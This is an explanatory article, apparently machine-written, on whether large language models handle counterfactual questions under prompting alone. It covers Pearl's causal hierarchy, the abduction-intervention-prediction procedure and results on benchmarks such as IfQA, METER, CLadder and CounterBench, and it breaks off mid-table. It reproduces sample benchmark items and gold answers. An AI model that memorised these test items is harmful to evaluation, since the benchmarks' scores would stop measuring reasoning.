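# Counterfactual reasoning in large language models without fine-tuning: what prompting studies show

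## What is a counterfactual question, and what counts as testing one by prompting alone?

A counterfactual question is about what would have happened if some fact had been different, given what did happen. Doctors reviewing a decision ask whether the patient would have recovered without the drug, and courts ask whether an injury would have occurred without the defendant's act. The altered assumption, such as "without the drug", is called the counterfactual premise.

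A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of the text it receives. Many tests of how well these models handle counterfactual questions use prompting alone, meaning that the researcher gives the model the question as text and does not change the model itself. What such a test can show depends on the kind of question and on what the developer had already trained the model to do.

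### Association, intervention, counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) illustrate with medical examples in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. We can answer a question of association, such as what a symptom tells us about a disease, from records of what occurs together. An example of a question of intervention is whether a headache will go away if I take an aspirin. Records can be misleading for this question, because people who take aspirin have more headaches than people who don't. A counterfactual question, such as whether the aspirin stopped my headache, compares what happened with what would have happened to the same person on the same afternoon without aspirin.

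In symbols, association concerns P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where we see x. Intervention concerns P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if we make x happen. A counterfactual concerns P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that y would have occurred under x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) points out that intervention questions are typically about the future and counterfactual questions about the past.

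Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level are almost never enough to answer questions at the next. Suppose that in a drug trial half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated ones. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure every patient who would otherwise have stayed ill and harm every patient who would otherwise have recovered. Both cases would produce the same trial figures, but a treated patient who recovered would have recovered anyway only in the first case. A bigger trial would not help distinguish them because, as Pearl (2013) explains in *Structural counterfactuals*, nobody can test the same patient both with and without the treatment.

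### Structural causal models and the three steps

To answer the question about the patient, we need to know, or assume, how the drug works. Pearl writes this down as a structural causal model, a set of equations saying how each variable depends on its causes and on unobserved factors. The model explains a set of variables V and takes the values of the background variables U from outside. Each variable in V has a function, vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), where paᵢ stands for its direct causes within the model and uᵢ for the background factors that affect it. A probability distribution P(U) describes how likely different background conditions are. Once the background variables have values, the equations determine the value of every variable in V.

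An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations as they are. Formally, we delete the equation for X, write X = x in its place, and call the altered model Mₓ. The counterfactual value Yₓ(u) is then whatever value Y takes in Mₓ under the same background conditions u. Pearl computes it in three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the unobserved factors from what was observed.
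2. Intervention (Pearl's own word is "action"): set X to its counterfactual value.
3. Prediction: run the altered model forward, using the background factors from the abduction step.

In the equation y = 3x + u, x is the hours of tutoring a student receives, y is the points the student gains on a test, and u is the effect of everything else, such as sleep and prior knowledge, which averages zero. One student had two hours of tutoring and gained 11 points. How many points would that student have gained with four hours?

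We start with abduction, solving 11 = 3 × 2 + u to get u = 5. This student did five points better than tutoring alone would explain. We then set x to 4, keep u at 5, and predict 3 × 4 + 5 = 17. A solver who skips abduction and uses the average value of u gets 12, which is instead the gain to expect from four hours of tutoring for a student we know nothing about.

The same equation gives a different number at each of Pearl's levels if we add one assumption. Suppose keen students sign up for more tutoring, so u averages 3 among students who choose four hours but still averages zero across all students.

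| Level | Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A student chose four hours. What gain should we expect? | 3 × 4 + 3 | 15 |
| Intervention | We assign four hours to a student picked at random. What gain should we expect? | 3 × 4 + 0 | 12 |
| Counterfactual | A student had two hours and gained 11. What would four hours have brought? | 3 × 4 + 5 | 17 |

Here the observation determines u exactly, but abduction often leaves several possible values, each with its own probability and counterfactual answer.

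The levels also correspond to the steps. According to *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023), the procedure with no abduction answers an intervention question, and with no intervention it answers a question of association. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, turn this into a criticism of many language-model tests. If the prompt supplies every relevant value, the model has nothing to infer, and a question phrased as "what would have happened" becomes a fresh calculation with new inputs. (Their own test hides a variable inside a short computer program.)

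A tutoring example in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. A student from a low-income household had no tutoring, studied five hours a week and scored 78. With tutoring, the example's equations give nine hours of study and a score of 85. Because those equations contain no unobserved term, the 85 follows from the tutoring and the household income, and a solver could ignore the 78.

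### Which facts stay fixed

Philosophers approached counterfactuals through ordinary language, which doesn't come with equations. On David Lewis's account, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the closest possible worlds where its premise is true, meaning those most similar to the actual world. To judge what would have happened if a glass had fallen, we consider worlds much like ours in which it falls and ignore those in which magic has made it unbreakable.

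The requirement of closeness matters because a premise on its own implies very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) uses Nelson Goodman's example of a match that nobody struck. If I had struck it, it would have lit, but only if there was oxygen, the match was dry, and many other conditions held, with no obvious end to the list. If the premise also places the match in a room without oxygen, the answer changes. Not every actual fact can be kept, because one of them is that the match never lit. Answering the question requires keeping nearly all the facts and dropping only those that depend on the change.

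How to do that in general is still disputed. Kit Fine objected to Lewis that "If Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a war" seems true, even though a world in which the button short-circuits and peace continues is far more like ours. Lewis replied by ranking the respects in which similarity counts, but critics found counterexamples to the ranking too. In one of them, you decline to bet on heads and the coin lands heads. "If you had bet, you would have won" sounds true, so we must be holding the result of the toss fixed, and Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases. A structural causal model handles the coin easily, because an intervention changes only what lies downstream of it and the toss does not depend on the bet. The toss is a background factor that keeps its actual value, as in the tutoring problem.

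Ordinary speakers don't always follow that convention, though. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) formalizes the alternative, in which the causal laws stay intact and the background conditions change to make the premise true. On that reading, a student who had taken four hours of tutoring might have been keener to begin with. The answer can also depend on context. W. V. Quine observed that if Caesar had commanded in the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb or catapults, depending on whether the conversation is about his ruthlessness or his weapons. A benchmark has to choose one answer to count as correct, called the gold answer. If the question doesn't specify what to hold fixed, a model can miss the gold answer without reasoning badly.

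### Prompting alone

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of a task, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Testing by prompting alone leaves the weights unchanged. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, established this way of testing. The 175-billion-parameter model received every task purely as text.

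A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no examples. For the tutoring problem, it would state the equation, what happened to the student, and the question. A few-shot prompt puts solved examples before the question; *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* typically used between 10 and 100. Success after few-shot prompting is somewhat weaker evidence of counterfactual reasoning, because the model can copy the procedure if every example works out u first.

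Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its intermediate reasoning before its answer, so that "u = 5" appears before "17". It doesn't require examples, so it can be combined with zero-shot prompts, as *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) did. Developers train reasoning models to produce long chains of thought before answering, so the contrast between prompts with and without this request largely disappears for these models. Scores for "direct" answers from a 2023 chat model and a current reasoning model may therefore come from the same prompt but involve very different amounts of reasoning.

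With any style of prompt, the model also draws on its parametric knowledge, which is stored in its weights rather than supplied by the prompt. To answer a counterfactual question, it must use some of this knowledge while setting aside whatever conflicts with the premise. The match question, for example, requires knowing about oxygen and friction. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) traces the difficulty to the training data. In the paper's notation, a question has a part T, which is 0 for the factual version and 1 for the counterfactual one, and a remainder Z. The paper argues that models train on answers drawn from P(Y | T = 0, Z), so they learn to approximate only the factual half. But real training text also contains many counterfactuals, in history books and accident reports for instance, so the claim is more plausible if it means that they are rarer than factual statements.

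### What "without fine-tuning" leaves open

Testing a model by prompting alone means only that the tester did not train it further. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text, which produces a base model. They then train chat models to follow instructions, and reasoning models on large numbers of problems, often in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. All of this training happens before the test and may include problems much like those in it. Outsiders can seldom find out, because most developers do not publish their training data.

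Even base models may have been trained on the kind of task a benchmark tests. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models on two standard benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics word problems). At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task-related data, and both gaps shrank to about half a point, which was no longer statistically significant. They attribute the original gaps to the newer models having already been trained on this kind of task during pretraining. This differs from leaked test questions, because a model can get better at a type of problem without having seen any item from the test.

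Neither benchmark contains counterfactual questions, so the result applies to them only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, because Vashishtha and colleagues built part of their counterfactual test from word problems in the style of GSM8K. They also found that reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers) on counterfactual code problems raised the accuracy of small Qwen models on such problems by a factor of 1.5 to 2. The same training improved the models' answers to counterfactual word problems that it had not included. So when a newer model outscores an older one under an identical prompt, the scores alone are not enough to tell whether the newer model has a broader ability to reason about alternatives or has simply had more practice with similar exercises.

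### Four designs of test

Most prompting studies use one of four designs.

- Everyday what-if questions describe an ordinary situation and ask how a change would have altered it; CRASS, a collection that Yang and colleagues reuse, has 274 of them.
- Tests with stated causal rules put the rules into the prompt and ask the model to derive the counterfactual answer from them.
- Tests with contrary premises ask the model to reason from a statement that contradicts known facts.
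- Changed-rule tasks take a familiar task and alter one of its rules, such as addition in base 9.

Not all of these designs test counterfactual reasoning in Pearl's sense. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes counterfactual questions from intervention questions and uses the term only for questions about whether an observed outcome would have been different. Other papers use the word more loosely. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) groups changed-rule tasks with tests of whether models can tell hypothetical statements from real ones. Wu and colleagues define a counterfactual as any variation on the default conditions of a task and informally compare their method to an intervention. A model can get a sum in base 9 right without performing abduction, because the sum involves no past event and nothing hidden to infer.

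## Can language models answer everyday what-if questions?

Everyday what-if questions don't include equations or special rules, so a model has to supply the causal knowledge itself. On one of the best-known collections of these questions, the models tested in 2023 got fewer than half the answers exactly right, while six leading models scored about 90% in 2026. However, a model can sometimes answer correctly without reasoning from the premise, because a single word in the question can be enough to suggest the answer.

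### From rewriting stories to choosing answers

In *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (2019), Qin and colleagues gave models a story and an event that changes it, and asked them to revise the story as little as possible to fit the event. Suppose Maya forgets her umbrella, arrives at work soaked, borrows a towel and then meets a new client. If she remembers the umbrella instead, the soaking and the towel have to go, but the client should stay. As with the unstruck match, the model has to work out what the change affects and what stays the same.

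Rewrites are hard to grade because many different versions can be good. A program that counts the words a rewrite shares with a reference version can also give a high score to a model that changes almost nothing.

Frohberg and Binder (2022) made grading easier with CRASS, a set of 274 multiple-choice questions based on counterfactual conditionals, with answers that people had validated. They tested GPT-3 and other models on it. A question in this style might describe a man who drops a glass on a stone floor and ask what would have happened if he had dropped it on a pillow. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Kıcıman and colleagues reported a GPT-4 result that later papers cite as 92% accuracy.

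That is roughly 250 correct answers, far too many for guesswork, but accuracy on questions like this doesn't show how GPT-4 found them. It could have worked through the change, or it could have associated the word "pillow" with an unbroken glass. Narrow testing was normal at the time. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*, found that earlier evaluations covered only 10% on average of the 46 causal tasks they considered, typically with one style of prompt and one measure of success.

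### Following the premise or reacting to a word

Li, Yu and Ettinger (2022), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, devised a way to tell the two apart. They gave each model the start of a text and compared the probabilities it assigned to two possible continuations, rather than asking it questions. Their longer version, *Counterfactual reasoning* (2023), has the same main scores, slightly different example sentences and further checks.

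One test item begins "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them" and continues "Families would feed cats with", followed by either "fish" or "cabbages". The premise makes "cabbages" the right choice, even though it conflicts with what the model has learned about cats. A factual version begins "Because cats are carnivores", which makes "fish" right, and a third version omits the first sentence to show which word the model favors without a premise. The test set includes 128 items from a psychology experiment on human readers and 10,720 more generated from templates.

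The study tested GPT-3 (the text-davinci-003 version) and four smaller models. For the generated items, the table shows how often each model gave the higher probability to the word that fits the counterfactual premise, such as "cabbages".

| Model | No premise | Factual premise | Counterfactual premise | Counterfactual premise, then "In reality" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 31.5% | 29.5% | 53.7% | 51.9% |
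| BERT | 35.2% | 14.3% | 34.2% | 39.4% |
| RoBERTa | 47.2% | 26.5% | 61.4% | 57.3% |
| MPNet | 36.6% | 15.6% | 66.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-3 | 14.7% | 2.5% | 71.3% | 28.0% |
| *Good performance* | *low* | *low* | *high* | *low* |

In the first three columns, every model except BERT favored "cabbages" more often after the counterfactual premise than without any premise, and GPT-3's rate rose from 14.7% to 71.3%. The increase could reflect counterfactual reasoning, or "vegetarians" could push a model toward "cabbages" simply because the two words tend to occur together.

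To test for this, Li and colleagues kept the counterfactual premise but began the next sentence with "In reality" (last column). The suggestive word is still there, but the correct answer is now "fish". A model that follows the meaning should switch to it, while one that reacts to the word should stay with "cabbages". MPNet, which had looked nearly as good as GPT-3, mostly stayed with the counterfactual answer. GPT-2 and RoBERTa hardly changed either, and BERT chose it more often. Only GPT-3's rate dropped sharply, to 28.0%. That is still almost twice its rate with no premise, so the word probably still influenced it. On the items from the psychology experiment, GPT-3's rate dropped much less, from 68.8% to 56.2%. Li and colleagues suspect that the generated items were easier because the suggestive word was further from the gap.

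A third experiment replaced the cats with unspecified "pets" so that models could not rely on stored knowledge. One version began "If the pets were vegetarians" and the other "Because the pets are vegetarians", and both continued "In fact, people feed the pets with". The right next word is "cabbages" after the "because" version and "fish" after the "if" version, which implies that the pets are not vegetarians. Since "vegetarians" appears in both versions, a model has to use the grammar to tell them apart.

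GPT-3 favored "fish" in 47.6% of the generated items after "if" and 32.2% after "because". The difference is in the right direction, but the model still chose the wrong word after "if" more than half the time. The gap was 9 points for MPNet, about 4 for GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and zero for BERT. GPT-3 did better on a small set adapted from another psychology experiment, where the figures were 62.5% and 33.3%. Many of those items contain some words that suggest one answer and some that suggest the other. In one, Helen would be in credit if she had received her student loan, and the model has to choose whether checking her bank balance leaves her worried or happy. Li and colleagues think that these conflicting cues cancel out, so the grammar can have more effect.

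Their follow-up tests support this. In a subset where GPT-3 had no strong initial preference, it favored "fish" 34.8% of the time after "If the pet had loved vegetables" and 27.3% after the "because" version. Adding "rather than meat" raised the figures to 48.5% and 47.0%, although the right answers had not changed. Moving the mention of meat to the front of the sentence lowered both figures again, with "because" now higher than "if". But GPT-3 did respond to tense, favoring "fish" only 14.0% of the time when the second sentence read "people would feed the pet", which makes vegetables the right food.

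Li and colleagues also argue that knowing a fact well helps a model to override it. GPT-3 had the strongest preference for the true continuation without a premise and the strongest preference for the counterfactual continuation with one. Across items, the two preferences had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.91, depending on the model and the set of items. I would not rely on that correlation because, as the paper describes them, both measures take the difference between the words in the same order. A positive correlation could then mean only that a word that fits the sentence well without a premise still fits well after one.

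Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have been trained on enough text to learn how "if" and "because" change which later words are likely, without any deeper grasp of hypothetical situations. This is close to the "causal parrots" argument that models repeat causal patterns from their training text. The test also relies on English grammar, which marks counterfactuals clearly. In Chinese, the same conditional can mean either "if it had rained today" or "if it rains today", and readers can tell which only by knowing the situation.

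All five models are now obsolete, so the percentages don't describe current models. The method still works for any model. A tester changes the right answer but keeps the suggestive word, then checks whether the model's answer changes to match.

### Questions about particular facts

The 3,800 questions in *IfQA* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) require more than common sense. The researchers paid 188 crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia passages, each with a counterfactual premise in an "if" clause, and had other workers check them. One example is which mountain would be the highest in the world if Mount Everest dropped by 300 meters. A model has to find Everest's height (8,848 meters), subtract 300 to get 8,548, and identify K2, at 8,611 meters, as the new highest mountain.

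The gold answers average fewer than two words, so a program can grade them. Exact match gives credit only when the model's answer equals the gold answer, while F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words.

In 2023, ChatGPT got 24.4% of the answers exactly right after seeing a few solved examples, using only what it had learned in training. Chain-of-thought prompting added about one percentage point. Missing facts were evidently a large part of the problem, because adding Wikipedia passages from a search program raised the score to 46.3% (57.8% on F1). The score rose that much even though the program's top 20 results included the right passage for only 60.5% of the questions.

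One question was what the maximum time difference across China would be if the country adopted local time zones. According to the passage, China spans almost five zones, and every system that Yu and colleagues compared on this question answered five hours. The gold answer is four, because the first and last of five zones are four hours apart.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, gave IfQA to six newer models in August 2026.

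| Model | Year | Wikipedia passages | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2023 | no | 24.4% |
| ChatGPT, chain-of-thought | 2023 | no | 25.6% |
| ChatGPT | 2023 | yes, from search | 46.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | not stated | 89.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2026 | not stated | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | not stated | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | not stated | 91.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | not stated | 92.6% |
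| Qwen3-Max | 2026 | not stated | 93.0% |

Wang and colleagues do not state whether they gave the models supporting passages, which affects how to interpret the improvement. If they did not, the new models must have recalled many obscure facts, such as the original release dates of old video games, as well as reasoned from them. If they did, the task was mostly reading and reasoning, and the fair comparison is with 46.3%, which the new scores still nearly double. Some of the gain could also come from the models having seen the questions before, since these have been available for download since 2023 and may have entered the training data.

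IfQA no longer distinguishes strong models from one another. All six scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 700, the size of one of its test sets. If Wang and colleagues used that set, the best and worst models differ by 23 correct answers, and the top two by three. The ranking is also almost unrelated to the models' general ability. Its correlation with a broad index of model performance is 0.09, where 1 would mean the same order.

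Some of the remaining errors may come from problems with the gold answers. One question supposes that the game *Elmo's ABCs* came out in North America at the same time as in Europe, and asks for the year of the European release. The game actually came out in North America in 1999 and in Europe in 2001. Yu and colleagues gave 1999 as the correct answer in the version of their paper released in May 2023, but 2001 in the version published that December. 2001 is the more natural answer, since the premise seems to move the American date, but a careful reader could defend either.

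Another question is which team LeBron James would have played for in 2018–19 if he had not been traded to the Los Angeles Lakers. The gold answer is the Cleveland Cavaliers, his previous team, but according to the passage he had already opted out of his Cleveland contract and could sign with anyone. The paper's main text doesn't include a human score, so it is hard to know how close a sensible reader would come to a perfect score.

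IfQA questions also often require little counterfactual reasoning. About three quarters of the answers appear word for word in the passage. For instance, a model only has to find the original date to say when the Tokyo Olympics would have started without Covid-19.

### Three questions about the same passage

In April 2026, Li, Huang and colleagues published a harder test in *METER*, with three multiple-choice questions about each of 4,145 short passages. The first is about a cause or effect described in the passage, the second about what a new action would bring about, and the third about what would have happened if a past event had been different. Because all three questions use the same passage, differences between their scores can't come from some passages being harder to read.

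Each question has five options, so random guessing would get about 20% right. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft the questions, answers and wrong options, which people then edited and filtered. To make the questions harder to answer from memory, they also dropped any pair of events that an advanced model considered causally linked without seeing the passage. The scores below are for prompts without examples.

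| | Stated cause or effect | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (100 sampled passages) | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 78.0% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.3% | 71.5% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.5% | 31.3% | 25.9% |

The best models nearly match people at finding a stated cause but trail them by about 18 points on counterfactual questions. Adding solved examples to the prompt narrowed the gap somewhat, raising Gemini 3 Pro's score to 77.5%. Model size also matters much more for counterfactuals. Qwen3-4B finds stated causes as well as a model eight times larger but trails it by 18 points on counterfactual questions.

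Flawed questions may account for part of the drop. One sample passage says that Aimery of Cyprus may have started calling himself king in the spring of 1196. The evidence is that the Pope addressed him as king in a letter that December. When a question asks why Aimery adopted the title, the answer marked correct is the Pope's letter, but the letter came months later, and the passage cites it only as evidence for the date.

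The counterfactual question is what would have happened if the Pope had called Aimery only "Lord of Cyprus". The gold answer is that Aimery would have had to make greater concessions to the new Catholic archdiocese to secure his legitimacy. One of the options marked wrong is that he would have sought a royal title from the Holy Roman Emperor, Henry VI. But the passage mentions that Henry's envoys arrived in Cyprus that same spring, and nothing in it makes the concessions clearly more likely.

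Five students who answered the sampled questions matched the gold answer on 91% of the counterfactuals. They should have struggled too if bad items were common, so such items are unlikely to explain most of the gap. However, the students had the same kind of background as the people who edited the questions, which may have helped them see what the question writers had in mind.

Each wrong option represents a particular kind of mistake, so the options a model picks give some idea of how it goes wrong. When Gemini 3 Flash missed a stated cause, it most often picked a true but irrelevant detail from the passage. On counterfactual questions, half of its wrong answers were claims with no basis in the passage, and another quarter contradicted the passage or the question.

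An experiment on Qwen3-4B points to one reason. When researchers blocked the answer options from drawing on the relevant sentences of the passage in the model's first 24 layers, accuracy on questions about stated causes fell from 82.7% to 57.9%, but accuracy on interventions and counterfactuals barely changed. The model seems to have answered the intervention and counterfactual questions largely from their wording and its stored knowledge, much as MPNet had reacted to "vegetarians". However, Qwen3-4B is a small model, and nobody outside Google or OpenAI can run the same experiment on Gemini or GPT-5.

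The results indicate that current models can usually accept a short premise and draw an immediate consequence from it, such as that K2 would be the highest mountain if Everest were 300 meters shorter. They are less reliable when the consequence depends on how the events in a particular passage are connected. Few of these questions require abduction. To answer the Everest question, for example, a model only has to change one height and compare the mountains again.

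## Can they work out a counterfactual from stated causal rules?

Two tests, CLadder and CounterBench, state all the causal rules in the prompt, so a solver can calculate the answer without the knowledge of the world that everyday what-if questions require. In 2023, GPT-4 got 60.6% of CLadder's counterfactual questions right, where guessing would get about 50%. In 2025, the best model in a wider comparison got about 80%. Results on CounterBench from 2026 conflict. Six leading models scored between 77% and 86% in one study, but several scored at chance in another.

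### CLadder: calculating with probabilities

Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder in 2023. It has 10,112 yes/no questions, of which 3,160 are about association, 3,160 about intervention and 3,792 about counterfactuals. A program generates them. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), it starts each question from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, where every variable has two possible values. It then chooses a question about the graph, computes the answer, and uses a template to turn everything into English.

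The questions use three kinds of variable names. Some name everyday causes and effects, such as smoking and infant mortality. Others swap in something irrelevant, so that a full moon affects the vaccination rate, and the rest use invented words, as in "zory affects gwet". A model that relies on stored knowledge instead of the stated rules should do worse on the second and third kinds.

*From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?* (Shrestha, Malberg and Groh, 2025) reproduces a counterfactual question in which the probability of high infant mortality is 88% for infants whose mothers don't smoke and 64% for infants whose mothers do. The question is whether high mortality would have been less likely for the infants with smoking mothers if their mothers had not smoked.

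Let X = 1 stand for a smoking mother and Y = 1 for high mortality. The question concerns only the infants with X = 1, and it compares what happened to them with what would have happened under X = 0:

E[Y₁ − Y₀ | X = 1] = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 1) − P(Y₀ = 1 | X = 1)

Statisticians call this the effect of treatment on the treated. The first term is the observed rate, 0.64, because these mothers did smoke. Nobody can observe the second term, but if the causal rules include no common cause of smoking and mortality, the two groups are comparable, and we can use the rate among nonsmokers' infants, 0.88, instead. The difference is 0.64 − 0.88 = −0.24, so in this invented world smoking lowered the risk by 24 percentage points, and the answer is "no". A model that answered from medical knowledge would get it wrong, even though the variables have everyday names.

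The causal graph matters because a common cause would change the calculation. If poverty (Z) made both smoking and infant mortality more likely, the solver would need the nonsmokers' rates for poor and better-off families separately, weighted by how common each kind of family is among smokers:

P(Y₀ = 1 | X = 1) = Σ_z P(Y = 1 | X = 0, Z = z) · P(Z = z | X = 1)

Neither version requires the solver to infer an individual infant's hidden circumstances. Vashishtha and colleagues criticized many tests for this kind of gap.

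### How models score on CLadder

With a plain prompt in 2023, GPT-4 scored 63.0% on association, 62.8% on intervention and 60.6% on counterfactuals. It scored about the same with everyday names (62.3%), implausible names (60.5%) and nonsense words (63.1%). This similarity is weak evidence of formal reasoning, because GPT-4 was only slightly better than guessing and its accuracy had little room to fall.

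Shrestha and colleagues gave 13 newer models a sample of 1,000 everyday questions, about 400 of them counterfactual. They had GPT-4o rewrite every question with implausible and nonsense names, then checked the results by hand. Their plain prompt asked for a "yes" or "no" at the end, so the models could calculate first.

| Model | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual | Counterfactual, implausible names | Counterfactual, nonsense names |
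|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.1% | 79.7% | 54.3% | 50.3% | 43.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.3% | 72.6% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.8% | 87.3% | 63.3% | 66.6% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.1% | 90.9% | 70.1% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 85.8% | 76.1% | 74.6% | 72.4% |
| o3-mini | 96.8% | 88.3% | 74.6% | 80.4% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 86.8% | 81.9% | 81.2% | 78.4% |
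| *Average of all 13* | *84.4%* | *83.8%* | *66.8%* | *66.3%* | *64.1%* |

*The first three columns of scores are for everyday names.*

By 2025, the stronger models answered nearly all the association questions correctly but still got roughly a fifth to a third of the counterfactual questions wrong. The two reasoning models in the table, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did best when the names were uninformative. Changing the names lowered most models' scores by only a few points, so stored knowledge about smoking or vaccination can't explain much of their success.

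Part of the improvement since 2023 may come from differences in test conditions. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 57.5% overall in this study but 52.2% in the original one, and the questions and model versions differed between the two. That 5.3-point difference is small compared with the 20-point gap between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 on counterfactuals.

Vamosi and Forkert (2026), in *CRAwDAD*, ran two smaller reasoning models on all of CLadder. They mainly wanted to know whether two models do better when they debate each other, but they also recorded how each did alone.

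| Model, working alone | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 93.8% | 89.8% | 71.5% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 90.7% | 77.3% | 67.9% | 78.0% |

The second model is a Qwen model that its developer trained on the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The prompt listed the steps of a causal calculation (a method called CausalCoT) and told the model to be confident, so these are not quite plain-prompt scores. But when Vamosi and Forkert tried a different prompt on 250 everyday counterfactual questions, the scores stayed almost the same, at 72.4% and 67.6%. Long reasoning doesn't guarantee a high score, since both models did worse on counterfactuals than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, did on the everyday questions in the other study.

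For comparison, three trained graduate students averaged 94.8% on 100 questions drawn from all three levels. The newest reasoning models come close, regularly scoring over 90% overall on the 9,866 new CLadder questions that Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated for *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*.

### Shortcuts in the questions

Clarke and colleagues doubt that those high scores reflect causal reasoning. They noticed that a solver can answer many CLadder questions by comparing the first two percentages and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". In the smoking question, for example, a solver can answer "no" without considering common causes, because 88 is larger than 64 and the question says "less likely".

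To test how well such patterns predict the answers, they trained a random forest on CLadder questions. A random forest is a simple statistical classifier made of many decision trees, and it cannot work through a causal graph. Using only superficial features of the text, it got 87% of unseen questions right.

Clarke and colleagues then deleted parts of the questions that a causal calculation should need. Removing the background, the causal graph or both lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they deleted percentages instead, so that nobody could calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

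The first of these results is weaker than it looks, because a solver who doesn't see the graph can sensibly assume there is no common cause, compare the two percentages and often be right. The same solver might still use a graph if given one. The second result is harder to reconcile with the model calculating its answers, although a model could still guess some of them from everyday knowledge.

The paper's explanation is that the models learned CLadder's patterns during training, because the program and thousands of sample questions have been public since 2023. Shrestha and colleagues had found no signs of memorization, but they tested for it by asking models to recall particular questions, which would not reveal learned shortcuts.

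The direct evidence for this explanation is limited. Clarke and colleagues picked four open models that had probably not seen CLadder, which scored between 52% and 64%. After fine-tuning on 2,000 examples, all four scored above 80%. This shows that the patterns are easy to learn. But the models are fairly small, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, so their low starting scores could reflect weaker reasoning as much as lack of exposure.

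### CounterBench: following chains of events

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) drops the probabilities. Each of its 1,200 questions describes five to nine events with names like "Ziklo", states which events cause which, and asks whether the last one would occur under some change. Exactly half of the correct answers are "yes".

A basic question changes one event. An example is whether Lumbo would occur without Ziklo, given that Ziklo causes Blaf, Blaf causes Trune, Trune causes Vork, and Vork causes Lumbo. Each rule becomes an equation, such as Blaf = Ziklo or Trune = Blaf, in which 1 means that the event occurs and 0 means that it does not. Setting Ziklo to 0 makes every later event 0, so the correct answer is "no".

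A joint question changes two events at once. In one of the paper's examples, Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk. The *absence* of Druk causes Plog, Plog causes Skrim, and either Skrim or Druk causes Zimb. Zimb causes Yurd, which causes Wrox. Would Wrox occur without Nuv and Splee?

1. Set Nuv = 0 and Splee = 0.
2. Druk = Nuv = 0.
3. Plog = not Druk = 1.
4. Skrim = Plog = 1.
5. Zimb = Skrim or Druk = 1.
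6. Yurd = Zimb = 1, and Wrox = Yurd = 1.

The answer is "yes". Splee is a distraction because it causes nothing. A solver who assumes that removing the first cause removes everything after it will miss the "not" in the rule about Plog and answer "no".

The other three types each add a complication. Nested questions contain one supposition inside another. Conditional questions include the fact that some event was observed. In backdoor questions, an earlier event causes both the event the question changes and a later event in the chain.

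Two doctoral students with expertise in causal inference averaged 97.75% on 200 of these questions, after practice examples and a discussion of the guidelines. The first models tested scored far lower. The table compares their plain-prompt scores with those that Wang and colleagues published in August 2026.

| Model | Year of study | Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2025 | plain | 39.8% |
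| GPT-4o mini | 2025 | plain | 50.4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2025 | plain | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2025 | plain | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | plain | 52.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2025 | plain | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 2026 | not stated | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2026 | not stated | 78.3% |
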